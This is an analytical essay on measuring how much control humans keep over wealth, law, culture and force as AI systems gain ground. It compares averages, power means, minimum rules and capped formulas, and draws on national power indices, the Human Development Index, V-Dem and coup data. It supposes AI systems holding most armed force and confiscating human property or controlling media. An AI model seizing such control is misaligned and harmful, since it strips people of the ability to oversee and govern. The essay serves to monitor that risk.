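Even if nobody can forecast the future from a share, an additive score might still be a reasonable way to rank profiles. Economists and decision analysts know fairly exactly when it is. The economist Gérard Debreu proved the central result in 1960, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa made it a working tool of decision analysis in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Suppose someone can rank all possible profiles, that tiny changes in the shares never make the ranking jump, and that at least three domains matter. Then a formula of the form

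$$V = v_W(x_W) + v_L(x_L) + v_C(x_C) + v_F(x_F)$$

can represent the ranking if and only if the trade-off between any two domains does not depend on the levels of the others. Each $v$ is a function that converts a share into points. The functions can be curved, so that the first tenth of force earns more points than the last. A weighted average is the special case in which all of them are straight lines, so it has to meet this independence condition and a further one as well.

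An example can test the condition. Suppose humans hold 0.60 of every domain, and someone offers them a swap that would raise their share of wealth to 0.80 and lower their share of culture to 0.50. With 0.60 of the force, they can protect what they own, so they might well accept. Now suppose they hold only 0.10 of the force, and there is an 80 percent chance that whoever holds the rest will confiscate all human property. The extra 0.20 of wealth is then worth only 0.04 on average. Nobody can confiscate people's beliefs and habits so quickly, so the loss of 0.10 of culture matters about as much as before, and humans should refuse.

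No additive formula can agree with both decisions. Accepting the swap means that

$$v_W(0.80) - v_W(0.60) > v_C(0.60) - v_C(0.50),$$

and refusing it means that the left side is smaller than the right. The share of force appears on neither side, because $v_F$ is the same before and after the swap and cancels out. Changing the weights or bending the curves doesn't help.

How badly the condition fails depends on how likely confiscation is. If the AI systems that run the police reliably obeyed the courts, property would be about as safe in case A as in case B, and an additive score might be a decent approximation. People would also need the score less, because they would have much less reason to worry about how much control they had kept.

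A weighted average is also fairly safe for measuring small changes. Near any profile, almost any smooth rule behaves like a weighted sum, for the same reason that a short stretch of a curve looks straight. Analysts who wanted to know whether human control rose or fell last year could use weights suited to the current profile and update them as the profile changed. But these weights would mislead in a comparison of A with B, whose shares of force differ by 0.50.

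Another possible repair is to replace the *nominal* share, which humans hold on paper, with the *effective* share, which humans could still use if someone opposed them. Suppose that in case A, opposition would cut the wealth share from 0.90 to 0.30 and the law share from 0.80 to 0.40, and leave culture and force unchanged. The equal-weight average would fall from 0.65 to 0.40, which seems closer to what people fear about case A. But force now affects the score through wealth and law as well as through its own share, so its real weight is much greater than the stated 0.25.

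### Where the weights come from

Analysts usually choose equal weights when they can't defend any others. Equal weights depend on the list of domains, so they are less neutral than they look, and changing the list can even reverse a ranking. Suppose an analyst splits force into armies and police, with human shares of 0.10 in each for case A and 0.60 in each for case B. With five equal weights, A scores $2.7/5 = 0.54$, and B is now ahead with 0.60.

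Expert judgment at least makes somebody responsible for the numbers. It works badly if the experts only answer a general question, such as how important force is compared with wealth. It is better to ask them about specific changes. An expert might imagine that humans control no domain and can gain full control of exactly one, then say which they would choose first, which second, and how much less the second is worth. But the answer may depend on the starting point. Someone who starts with nothing might want force first, while someone who already commands the army might want the courts. An expert who answers like that has rejected the independence condition, not made a careless mistake, and no set of weights will express their view.

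Experts will also disagree, and averaging their answers can hide how close the result is. Suppose three experts give force weights of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40 and divide the rest equally. The average is 0.317, which puts A ahead by about 0.001. If the third expert had chosen 0.42, B would have been ahead. Sahoo proposes letting citizen assemblies choose the weights for the cultural index, which would make the choice more legitimate but no more stable.

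The remaining method fits the weights to outcomes. Analysts collect many past contests, record what each side had, and find the formula that best predicts who won. This replaces opinion with evidence, and researchers who study national power have done it.

### What national power measures can teach

The best-known measure of national power is built almost exactly like a weighted average of human shares. According to *Multi and Double Variable Evaluations for Measuring State Capability* (2024), David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced the data behind it in the early 1970s. Their Composite Index of National Capability (CINC) is the plain average of a country's shares of six world totals: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A country with 0.20 of the world's people, 0.10 of its city-dwellers,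 0.06 of its steel production, 0.06 of its energy use, 0.12 of its soldiers and 0.06 of its military spending would score 0.10.

The political scientist Michael Beckley objects that figures like these are gross, not net. A large population produces a lot, but a country also has to feed, police and defend it, and can use only what remains against other countries. His example is the nineteenth-century Opium Wars, which China lost despite having more than twice Britain's GDP and an army of 800,000 against a British force of 7,000.

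In principle Beckley would draw up a balance sheet for each country and subtract liabilities from assets, as ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholarly discussion of his book, describes. Since the data for that rarely go back far enough, he multiplies GDP by GDP per person, which serves as a rough indicator of efficiency. The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics* traces the idea to the economic historian Paul Bairoch, who suggested that a formula combining total and per capita GDP could capture a nation's strength. If $G$ is GDP and $N$ is population, the measure is

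$$G \times \frac{G}{N} = \frac{G^2}{N}.$$

As a rough calculation, if China has twice Britain's GDP and fifteen times its population, China's figure is $4/15$ of Britain's, or a little over a quarter.

Researchers test such a measure against history by comparing the two sides of each war. thirdwave's *The Power of Nations Code* (2021), one programmer's re-run of Beckley's test, converts each measure into a fraction between 0 and 1 that compares the country that started the war with its opponent. It then uses a regression to check how well the fraction predicts whether the country that started the war won. If the fraction is one side's value divided by the sum of both, China gets 0.67 against Britain on GDP alone and 0.21 on Beckley's measure.

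Beckley's formula multiplies rather than averaging weighted shares, so the value of extra GDP depends on how many people the country has. A weighted average leaves out this kind of dependence. A larger population always raises a country's CINC score, but it lowers the score under Beckley's formula unless production rises too. Specialists with two centuries of data disagree about whether population should count for or against a country, so nobody should be very confident about the weight of culture in a score for human control.

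In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested how well the capability ratio, the usual measure of relative power, predicts the results of militarized disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as wars. The ratio is one country's CINC score divided by the sum of both countries' scores. They found it "barely better than random guessing". They then used machine learning to build a new measure from the same underlying data, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, which predicted outcomes about ten times better. Because the ratio improved so little on guessing, a tenfold gain can still leave a lot unexplained. If the ratio removed 1 percent of the prediction error, for example, the new score would remove about 10 percent.

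Since both measures use the same data, most of the capability ratio's weakness must come from how it combines the six components. Taking a plain average and then a ratio discarded most of their useful information about who would win. The choice of measure can also change a study's conclusion. When Carroll and Kenkel repeated an earlier study of power and conflict using their score instead of the ratio, their result contradicted the original.

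This is fairly strong evidence against trusting an equal-weight average of shares just because the shares are accurate, but weaker evidence about what to use instead. A fitted score describes the contests in its data, and Carroll and Kenkel's data cover human-run countries that threatened or fought one another. Nobody has a comparable record of contests between humans and AI systems over wealth, force, law and culture. Analysts could fit weights to struggles between human groups, but they would have to assume that the same factors decide contests between humans and AI systems. AI systems that can copy themselves, coordinate quickly and do without food might gain much more than human groups do from a small share of force, or much less from a large population.

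### Counting the same thing twice

CINC also counts some things more than once, a problem that any sum over domains has to deal with. A soldier who lives in a city appears in total population, urban population and military personnel, and the soldier's pay appears in military spending.

Many assets count toward more than one of the four domains. A company that makes military drones is part of its owners' wealth and may also give them some control over force. A television network counts toward both wealth and culture. Suppose a network makes up 0.02 of all wealth and 0.06 of the control over culture, and passes from human owners to an AI system. With equal weights, this single transfer lowers the human score twice, by 0.005 through wealth and by three times as much, 0.015, through culture.

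Counting an asset in two domains is a mistake if its owners can't use both kinds of control at once. A television network can earn money and shape opinion with the same broadcast, so losing it would reduce human control over both wealth and culture. But a data centre might only have the capacity to run a profitable business or direct a fleet of drones, not both. Counting it in full under both wealth and force would then credit humans with control they could never exercise at the same time. An analyst could divide it between the two domains according to how its owners would use it, but they would probably use it differently in peacetime and in war.

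## Weakest-link rules and the rules in between

In an average, a small gain in humans' share of control over wealth can offset the loss of their last control over force. Anyone who objects to this will want a rule under which a very low share in one area pulls the whole score down. Many rules do this, and their results can differ from one another as much as they differ from the average.

The rules differ mainly in how much compensation they allow. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) divides compensation into three classes. Compensation is *full*, as in the weighted average, if a gain in one domain makes up for a loss in another at a fixed rate, however low the falling share gets. It is *partial* if a gain can still make up for a loss, but the gain needed grows as the falling share gets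 lower. There is *no* compensation, as with the minimum, if human gains elsewhere can't raise the score above the level that the lowest share allows.

### One dial from the average to the minimum

The *power mean* is a family of averages that covers this whole range with one adjustable exponent, $p$. With weights that sum to 1, the formula is

$$M_p = \left(w_W x_W^{\,p} + w_L x_L^{\,p} + w_C x_C^{\,p} + w_F x_F^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

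Computing it means raising each share to the power $p$, taking the weighted average, and then raising that average to the power $1/p$. With $p = 0.5$ and equal weights, the square roots of A's shares are 0.949, 0.894, 0.894 and 0.316. Their average is 0.763, and squaring that gives 0.58. An exponent below 1 widens the gaps between low shares and narrows those between high ones, so the 0.10 in force lowers the result more than it would in a plain average.

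The formula is undefined at $p = 0$, but as $p$ approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which for four equally weighted shares is the fourth root of their product. As $p$ falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest share.

| Exponent | Rule | Elasticity | Score of A | Wealth that makes up for losing 0.01 of force in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | infinite | 0.65 | 0.01 |
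| 0.5 | (no common name) | 2 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 1 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.5 | 0.29 | no amount |
| −∞ | Minimum | 0 | 0.10 | no amount |

Profile B scores 0.60 on every row, because any average of four equal numbers is that number.

The exponent sets the exchange rate between domains. If humans lose a little of share $j$, the amount of share $k$ that restores the score, per unit lost, is

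$$\frac{w_j}{w_k}\left(\frac{x_k}{x_j}\right)^{1-p}.$$

In profile A the share of wealth is nine times the share of force. With equal weights, offsetting a tiny loss of force therefore takes a gain in wealth $9^{1-p}$ times as large. The gain equals the loss on the arithmetic mean, and is 9 times the loss on the geometric mean and 81 times on the harmonic mean. The elasticity of substitution, $1/(1-p)$, measures how easily one share replaces another. It is infinite when the exchange rate between shares never changes and zero when no exchange is possible.

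Under the harmonic mean, humans whose share of force fell from 0.10 to 0.09 could not regain their old score even by gaining all the wealth, law and culture, which would leave them at 0.28. The harmonic mean is still partially compensatory by the definitions above, but shares can't rise above 1, so gains can offset only a limited loss. The geometric mean also has a limit, though it allows gains to offset larger losses. Under it, humans with 0.10 of force and all the wealth, law and culture would score 0.56, which is less than B.

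With equal weights, A ranks above B when the exponent is higher than about 0.61, and below B when it is lower. Since 0.61 is nearer to the arithmetic mean (exponent 1) than to the geometric mean (exponent 0), a mild dislike of very low shares is enough to make someone prefer B, even if they don't believe that "a chain is only as strong as its weakest link". The crossing point also depends on the weights. If force had only 10 percent of the weight, A and B would tie at an exponent of about −0.44, and if it had about 32 percent, they would tie on the arithmetic mean. We therefore can't tell from someone's preference between A and B whether they care especially about force or dislike low shares in general.

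Averaging over many exponents avoids having to choose one. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) does this for the abilities of AI systems, using every exponent from −1 to 1. The same calculation gives A a score of about 0.48, well behind B. But the range is also a choice, and exponents from 0.5 to 1 would give A about 0.62, ahead of B. *Monitoring Multidimensional Phenomena with a Multicriteria Composite Performance Interval Approach* (Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero, 2021) reports both extremes instead. This would give A a range from 0.10 to 0.65 and B a single point at 0.60.

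Every power mean with a finite exponent satisfies the independence condition, because it ranks profiles the same way a sum of curved terms does. If the value of wealth depends on who controls the police, changing the exponent will not capture that dependence.

### What "weakest link" can mean

People use "weakest link" for at least four different claims:

- The lowest share sets the score.
- A share of zero in any domain makes the score zero.
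- A share below some threshold puts a cap on the score.
- Only certain domains can put a cap on the score.

Profiles A and B don't separate these claims very well, because A's low share is in force, which many people already think is special. In Profile C, humans hold 0.90 of wealth, 0.80 of force, 0.80 of law and only 0.05 of culture. They run the armies, the courts and most businesses, but AI systems make and select nearly everything people read, watch and believe.

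| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Geometric mean | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Average, with a cap from any share below 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Average, with a cap from force and law only | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

The geometric mean is the usual way to make a zero in any domain produce a zero overall, but as da Silva Vieira and colleagues note, it works as a veto only at exactly zero. If the human share of force in A fell to 0.01, A would still score 0.28, more than the 0.25 for a profile in which humans held a quarter of everything. The geometric mean is therefore little help to someone who worries about humans having almost no control over armies.

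A threshold deals with "almost none" directly. In the table, any share below 0.20 caps the profile's score at that share. But this makes the score jump at the threshold. Profile A would score 0.675 with 0.20 of force, and 0.19 with 0.19 of force. A cap that rises gradually avoids this. For example, the cap could be five times the low share, so that it reaches 1 when the share reaches 0.20. A would then score 0.50 and C would score 0.25, and a small change in force would never change the score by more than about five times as much.

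The last row uses

$$S = \min(\bar{x},\, x_F,\, x_L),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the equal-weight average of all four shares. People who think that losing armed force or rule-making outweighs anything humans keep elsewhere need a rule of this form. The plain minimum does not express their view. It puts C below A, so on that rule losing culture is worse than losing the army. It also treats every domain alike, which is exactly what they deny.

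A large weight on force doesn't do the same job as the cap. If force gets 40 percent of the weight and the other domains 20 percent each, the scores are 0.54 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.67 for C, the same order as in the last row. But if humans kept 0.10 of force and gained everything else, they would score 0.64 and overtake B. Raising the weight of force to 45 percent is just enough to prevent that, but then humans who commanded every army and controlled nothing else would score 0.45. Under the cap they would score zero, because they would have no control over law. The cap fits the claim that humans can't do without force better than a heavy weight does, because it holds the score down when they lack force instead of adding a large amount when they have it.

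### Objections to the minimum

The minimum depends only on the lowest domain, so gains and losses in the others don't change it as long as they stay above that score. In profile A, humans would score 0.10 whether they had complete control over wealth, law and culture or only 0.11 in each.

Defenders of a weakest-link rule can answer that real bottlenecks work this way. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues cite Liebig's law of the minimum, under which the nutrient in shortest supply limits a crop's growth. If a field lacks phosphorus, more nitrogen doesn't help, and a measure of soil quality that rose with the nitrogen would mislead the farmer. This is a good answer where a bottleneck exists, but somebody would have to show that each of the four domains is a bottleneck for human control.

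Ties are easier to fix. When two profiles have the same lowest share, one can compare their second-lowest shares, then their third-lowest, and so on. A would then rank above the profile with 0.11 in the other three domains, but this method gives only a ranking, not a score.

Neither reply deals with a worse case. Suppose that in profile C humans gain 0.01 of culture but give up almost everything else, so that they hold 0.06 of every domain. The minimum rises from 0.05 to 0.06, so by this rule human control has increased, even though humans have handed over most of the world's armies, courts and property. Comparing the second-lowest shares doesn't help, because the lowest shares already differ. Averaging the minimum with the arithmetic mean does help, since that score falls from 0.34 to 0.06, but it again lets a high share in one domain partly make up for a low share in another.

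Measurement error is the other main objection. Suppose researchers know only that the human share of force in A is between 0.05 and 0.30. The arithmetic mean then lies between 0.64 and 0.70, but the minimum lies between 0.05 and 0.30. Errors also lower the minimum on average, because the lowest estimate tends to be an underestimate. If each of B's four shares has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.10, the lowest estimate will average about 0.50, although every true share is 0.60. With ten domains instead of four, it would average about 0.45, so a longer list of domains would make humans look weaker.

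The political scientists Munck and Verkuilen suggest a partial remedy in *Trazendo de volta a mensuração* (2016). Their Electoral Democracy Index multiplies four components, so one mistaken zero would make a country's whole score zero. They therefore define zero narrowly, as the complete absence of something democracy needs, and require convincing evidence before they assign it. A score for human control could likewise apply a cap only when the evidence for a low share was very strong. That would reduce false alarms but delay true ones, which is a serious drawback if humans can lose control without noticing.

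The minimum demands less than an average in two respects. Splitting force into armies and police, or relabelling 0.80 as 0.65 in law and culture, reversed the ranking of A and B under the plain average, but neither changes the minimum. The minimum still needs some common scale, because "lowest" has no meaning unless we can tell whether 0.10 of force is a lower level of control than 0.80 of law.

### The price of the lowest share

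The best-known switch away from the arithmetic mean is in the Human Development Index, published by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). The index combines life expectancy, education and income per person, each converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Until 2010 it took the arithmetic mean of the three. Critics objected that this made them perfect substitutes, and the 2010 report adopted the geometric mean, under which a high score on one only partly compensates for a low score on another. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, calls this arguably the report's most significant innovation in measurement.

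Switching to the geometric mean lowered the value that the Human Development Index placed on longevity in all but eight of the 169 countries. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income would make up for one year less of life expectancy, leaving a country's score unchanged. The answer was about \$9,000 per person per year in the richest countries and \$0.51 in Zimbabwe. A policy that raised the average Zimbabwean's annual income by 52 cents and shortened their life by a year would therefore have raised the country's score. The index valued a year of life over 17,000 times more highly in the richest country than in the poorest, although average incomes differed by a factor of 460.

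This happened because the geometric mean responds to proportional changes. Zimbabwe's income was so close to the bottom of the index's scale that a few extra cents raised its income score by a large proportion, which could offset a large loss of health. The geometric mean gives the most weight to changes in the lowest component, whether or not that component matters most.

Human control would have the same problem. In profile C the lowest human share is culture, at 0.05. If it rose to 0.06 while the human share of force fell from 0.80 to 0.67, the geometric mean would stay the same. Someone who adopted the geometric mean because they were worried about force would therefore be using a measure that, in this case, lets a gain of 0.01 in culture make up for a loss of 0.13 in force.

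Francisco Rodríguez, defending the index for the UNDP, argued that its trade-offs were irrelevant and that it was incorrect to calculate them. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that Rodríguez also faulted the old index for assuming constant trade-offs, which makes no sense if trade-offs are irrelevant. Ravallion seems right. People abandoned the arithmetic mean because they disliked its trade-offs, so they ought to examine the new ones.

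An index can also be judged by how sensibly it ranks cases. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, proposed an alternative index. A reply, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, found that the alternative had more sensible trade-offs but that the official index ranked countries more sensibly. The reply traces each fault to particular assumptions and shows how to build an index without them. Human control has no accepted ranking of cases to check a rule against, so people would have to rely more on judging the trade-offs.

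### When the choice of rule makes a difference

In many real data sets, the choice of rule hardly matters. Munck and Verkuilen compared four rules for their index: the product, the minimum, the geometric mean and the arithmetic mean. All four put the cases in nearly the same order, though the average score was 0.92 with the arithmetic mean and 0.82 with the product. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) rates countries using thousands of expert judgements. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026) report in *Methodology* that V-Dem's official formula for electoral democracy correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with purely additive, purely multiplicative and other versions.

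This agreement between the formulas is reassuring about democracy but much less so about human control. Coppedge and colleagues explain that the formulas agree because most of the components are strongly correlated. For example, countries with clean elections usually have a free press. When all the shares are high or all are low, every rule gives roughly the same answer, as with profile B.

Da Silva Vieira and colleagues tested what happens when the components conflict. They invented ten countries with figures for carbon dioxide emissions, use of materials, life expectancy, education and income, and ranked them by 17 methods. One method was the arithmetic mean, and 13 of the other 16 had a correlation with it of 0.88 or more. The two countries whose ranks varied most were ones they had deliberately made lopsided. One had the worst figures on both environmental measures and ranked anywhere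 from first to last. The other was worst on all three social measures and ranked anywhere from joint second down to last.

Much of that spread came from two methods that derive the weights from the data. Without them, the first country ranked between sixth and tenth and the second between fifth and tenth, while the others moved by at most two or three places. Replacing equal weights with chosen ones shifted the ranking about as much as changing the rule did. The data are fictitious and cover only ten countries, so the exact figures don't generalize, but the mechanism does because it follows from the formulas.

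The methods' labels were a poor guide to how they behaved in the test, so calling a score "non-compensatory" doesn't guarantee that it will react if humans lose control over force. One method compares countries in pairs, gives the win to the country that does better on more measures, and ranks countries by their number of wins. In a strict sense this allows no compensation, since a huge lead on one measure can't offset a narrow defeat on another. Yet it ranked the environmentally disastrous country sixth, because that country did well on the three social measures. Applied to human control, the method would prefer A to B by three domains to one, even if humans had no control over force at all.

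The choice of rule determines the answer when AI systems gain on humans at different paces in wealth, force, law and culture. If the pace were about the same in all four, an analyst could use the simplest rule, but nothing ensures that it would be. A government might keep humans in command of weapons by law while letting AI systems take over most of the media, which leads towards C, or automate its military quickly while protecting human property, which leads towards A.

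### Matching the formula to the concept

The rule has to come from what people mean by the thing they are measuring, since the data can't determine it. Goertz, in *Social Science Concepts and Measurement*, treats aggregation and substitutability as part of a concept's structure. If a concept no longer applies when any one of its parts is missing, the parts are necessary conditions, and a product or a minimum fits. If the parts can substitute for one another, a sum fits better.

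Munck and Verkuilen argue that electoral democracy has the first structure. It requires the right to vote, clean elections, a free choice of candidates, and offices that the winners get to hold. Soviet-type systems let every adult vote, but voters had no choice of candidates and the people they elected did not hold the real power, so universal suffrage did not make these systems any more democratic. Munck and Verkuilen compare this to production in economics, where output stops if one essential input is missing.

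Coppedge and colleagues accept that argument but think the opposite one is sound too. Swiss women could not vote in national elections until 1971, yet they could join associations, protest and read an independent press, and Switzerland was clearly more democratic than Italy under Mussolini. Multiplication would hide much of that difference. V-Dem's electoral democracy index therefore averages the weighted average of five components with their product. V-Dem (2026) also publishes the two numbers separately, so users who favour one argument can use the number based on it.

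An equal-weight version of this compromise would give A 0.354, B 0.365 and C 0.333. B scores highest, but by so little that ordinary measurement error could reverse the result. Averaging two rules that disagree about A and B usually produces a near tie between them, which may accurately describe someone who is torn but doesn't help much in making a decision.

V-Dem has another formula that is closer to the claim about force and law. Its broader indices, such as the one for deliberative democracy, combine electoral democracy $P$ with a further quality $H$:

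$$D = 0.25\,P^{1.585} + 0.25\,H + 0.5\,P^{1.585}H.$$

The exponent makes moderate levels of electoral democracy count for less, and Coppedge and colleagues chose 1.585 so that a country with $P = 0.5$ and a perfect $H$ scores exactly 0.5. Good public deliberation still raises a dictatorship's score, but it adds much more in a country with real elections.

If the human share of force replaces $P$ and the average of the other three shares replaces $H$, A scores 0.23, B 0.39 and C 0.53. This is the same order as under the cap from force and law, but gains elsewhere still count. Humans with 0.10 of force who gained all the wealth, law and culture would rise from 0.23 to 0.27, which is still far behind B. A formula of this type seems better than a hard cap for someone who thinks one domain is special but isn't certain of it.

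Nothing in the formula justifies choosing force for the special role. If culture had that role instead, A would score 0.54, B 0.39 and C 0.21, which reverses the order.

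## Does losing armed force outweigh everything else?

The usual reason for giving force a special role is that whoever controls armies and police can seize property, suspend laws and suppress speech. People who hold only wealth, law and culture can't reliably take the armies and police back. On this view, the human share of force limits humans' effective share of everything else. In case A, humans would keep 0.90 of the wealth only as long as the AI systems with the weapons let them.

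The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave a classic version of the argument in *Leviathan* (1651), writing that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He argued that the courts are useless to a sovereign who hands over the army, because nobody will carry out their judgments. But in the same passage he added that the army is useless to a sovereign who hands over the power to raise money, and that one who gives up control of doctrine will face rebellion. His argument therefore better supports a rule under which losing any one of several domains can ruin overall control than a rule that singles out force.

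Realists, who think states compete for power because no authority stands above them, make a similar argument about war. E. H. Carr, in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), called war the *ultima ratio*, or last resort, of power in international relations. Two countries can bargain over trade for decades without fighting, but each knows who would probably win a war. According to Kitchen, realists infer that military capacity and the economy that pays for it mainly decide competition between states.

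### Evidence from coups

Coups are a good test of whether armed force can seize wealth and legitimacy, since a small armed group faces a society that holds nearly all of both. Powell and Thyne (2011) introduced the most widely used dataset in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*. They define a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive. A coup succeeds if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days. By October 2023 the dataset contained 492 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded and 247 failed, according to Voice of America's *Coups in Africa*.

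Later events have hardly moved the rate. The German broadcaster DW reported that soldiers deposed the heads of state of Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in late 2025 and failed to take over Benin. Another attempt failed in Niger on 29 August 2026. Powell and Thyne added Niger provisionally and announced that substantial revisions to the data would follow. Researchers using other definitions also find that about half of attempts succeed. The Colpus dataset has 299 successes in 601 attempts since 1946, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel*, an article by the head of the team that compiles the dataset. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 472 successes and 408 failures since 1945, a success rate of 54 percent.

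A success rate of one in two is high for people who often command only part of an army. However, officers who expect to fail mostly don't try, so the rate describes attempts made at favourable moments. The Cline Center also lists 281 conspiracies that never became attempts, and counting those as failures would lower its figure to 41 percent. Attempts are also rare, even though armed forces could threaten the government in almost any country in any year. The draft study *coups and regimes* compares 491 attempts with more than 12,000 country-years (a country-year is one country observed for one year). That makes an attempt in about 4 percent of country-years and a success in about 2 percent.

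Soldiers who succeed in a coup can quickly override the law. According to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), Niger's new rulers dissolved the political parties after the 2023 coup, and their leader, General Abdourahamane Tchiani, extended military rule until at least 2030. Neighbouring states imposed sanctions and threatened to invade, but he stayed in power. VOA's most prominent example of a coup that outsiders reversed is the one in Sierra Leone in 1997, when the West African bloc already had a large peacekeeping force in the country.

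Tchiani justified the coup by citing the elected government's failure to contain jihadist insurgents, but under his rule the insurgents expanded their attacks and reached the capital in 2026. Commanding the army gave him a lot of control over who governs Niger but little over how safe it is.

### Why some coups succeed

In *Seizing power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied why some coups succeed, drawing on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He concluded that a coup is a *coordination game*, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to choose. An officer who hears that a coup has begun can't easily tell whether it will succeed, and picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains.

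An officer's own opinion may matter little in a coup. Suppose he mildly prefers the government, so that siding with it is worth 1 to him if it wins, siding with the plotters is worth 0.8 if they win, and being on the losing side is worth 0. If he thinks the plotters will win with probability $p$, joining them is worth $0.8p$ and staying loyal is worth $1-p$, so he joins whenever $p$ is above about 0.56. The plotters can therefore win him over, despite his preference, by convincing him that most of the army has already joined. If enough officers reason like him, that claim becomes true even if it was false when the plotters made it.

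Singh calls this bluff "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. He found that higher-ranking plotters succeed more often, presumably because a general's claim to speak for the army is easier to believe than a lieutenant's. The 2026 mutiny in Niger fits this pattern, as the mutineers reportedly included junior officers and frontline soldiers. *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026) reports that they attacked sites around the capital and that state television went off the air for about an hour. The presidential guard drove them back from the palace and, with Russian help, retook an air base.

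The same pattern appears in the Colpus data. Coups in which nobody threatens force, usually because the security services remain united under a senior command, succeed 85 percent of the time, compared with less than 40 percent for coups that lead to more than 1,000 deaths. The violence may not cause the failures, since heavy fighting mostly happens when the army has already split. Plotters may not need vehicles, either. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* notes that Thailand's army used no tanks in its 2014 coup, and that Turkey's army intervened in politics in 2007 by posting a commentary on its website.

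All this supports the first premise, provided that "force" means the obedience of armed people and not just the number of weapons. A general controls the tanks under his command only if their crews obey him, and the crews will obey him only if they expect other crews to. Force also decides many failed attempts to take power. For example, when Senegal's prime minister Mamadou Dia attempted a coup in 1962, he failed because he could not win over the military.

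### Whether unarmed people can take force back

If control over force consists largely of soldiers' obedience, unarmed people might win it back by changing soldiers' minds. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that because the governed always outnumber their governors, rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion". A Roman emperor might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, Hume wrote, but he had to lead his guards by their opinion. The guards had to believe that serving him was right, or at least in their interest.

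Hume's reply leaves force as important as before but implies that a dictator shares control of his army with its soldiers. The rest of society has some influence over those soldiers through their parents, debts and religion.

The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected the best-known evidence on how much this influence is worth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011). Later data appear in Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*. They cover mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a national leadership, expel an occupier or secede. A campaign counts as a success if it achieved its aim within a year of its peak. Among the 565 campaigns that had ended, the outcomes were:

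| Outcome | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Nonviolent campaigns keep their advantage when Chenoweth controls for the type of government, its repression and its military capacity. The explanation is close to Hume's. Nonviolent campaigns draw in more people from more parts of society, so more of the people who keep the government running have a reason to stop doing so. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. Business owners and trade unions can also withdraw their cooperation.

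Since 2010, however, fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns and only 8 percent of violent ones have succeeded. Chenoweth considers whether governments have become better at repression but puts more weight on changes in the movements. Average peak participation fell from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent after 2010, and movements relied too much on demonstrations and too little on strikes. These changes may well explain much of the nonviolent decline, but they can't explain why armed campaigns also did worse. The loss of Cold War sponsors probably explains part of the armed decline, but if governments had also become harder to overthrow, that would explain some of both declines.

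Some of the successes also look less secure when compared with the coup data. Chenoweth credits popular movements with the fall of Hosni Mubarak in Egypt in 2011 and of Omar al-Bashir in Sudan in 2019. VOA lists both men among the leaders deposed by coups. Both descriptions seem right, since crowds filled the streets and soldiers then removed the president. The army later took power from the civilians who followed, in Egypt in 2013 and in Sudan in 2021. The protesters had persuaded soldiers to abandon a ruler but had not gained lasting command of the army.

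The second premise is only that holders of wealth, law and culture can't *reliably* take force back. This is true, because a failure rate of one in three is too high to count as reliable. But it doesn't mean they never can, and a rule that capped people's control at their share of the weapons would have given the crowds in Serbia almost no chance of success.

### Is force the ultimate resource?

Scholars of international relations have had a similar debate about whether force is useful for anything besides fighting. Robert Art argued in *American Foreign Policy and the Fungibility of Force* (1996) that it is. Force has *spillover effects*. When American troops protected Western Europe after 1945, governments there could integrate their economies without fearing one another. Force also allows *linkage*, in which a state trades protection for a concession on something unrelated. For example,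 West Germany supported the dollar in the 1960s, when it depended on American troops. But Art, though a leading defender of the fungibility of force, ranked wealth and political skill as more versatile than military power.

Baldwin argues that the usefulness of armed force also depends on the task. Nuclear bombers may deter a nuclear attack, but they were little help in rescuing the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea captured in 1968. Weapons designed for a first strike may even make deterrence harder, presumably because they give a frightened opponent a reason to shoot first. He also complains that many writers on the balance of power assume, without admitting it, that power means the ability to win wars.

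Kitchen rejects any permanent hierarchy of power resources. In his view, superior military power does not generally decide even armed conflicts. Weaker parties can make victory more damaging for the stronger side, and some resist psychologically in ways that nobody can quantify. He adds that nuclear-armed states have had serious disputes without using significant force against each other, which is hard to reconcile with a simple ranking that puts force first.

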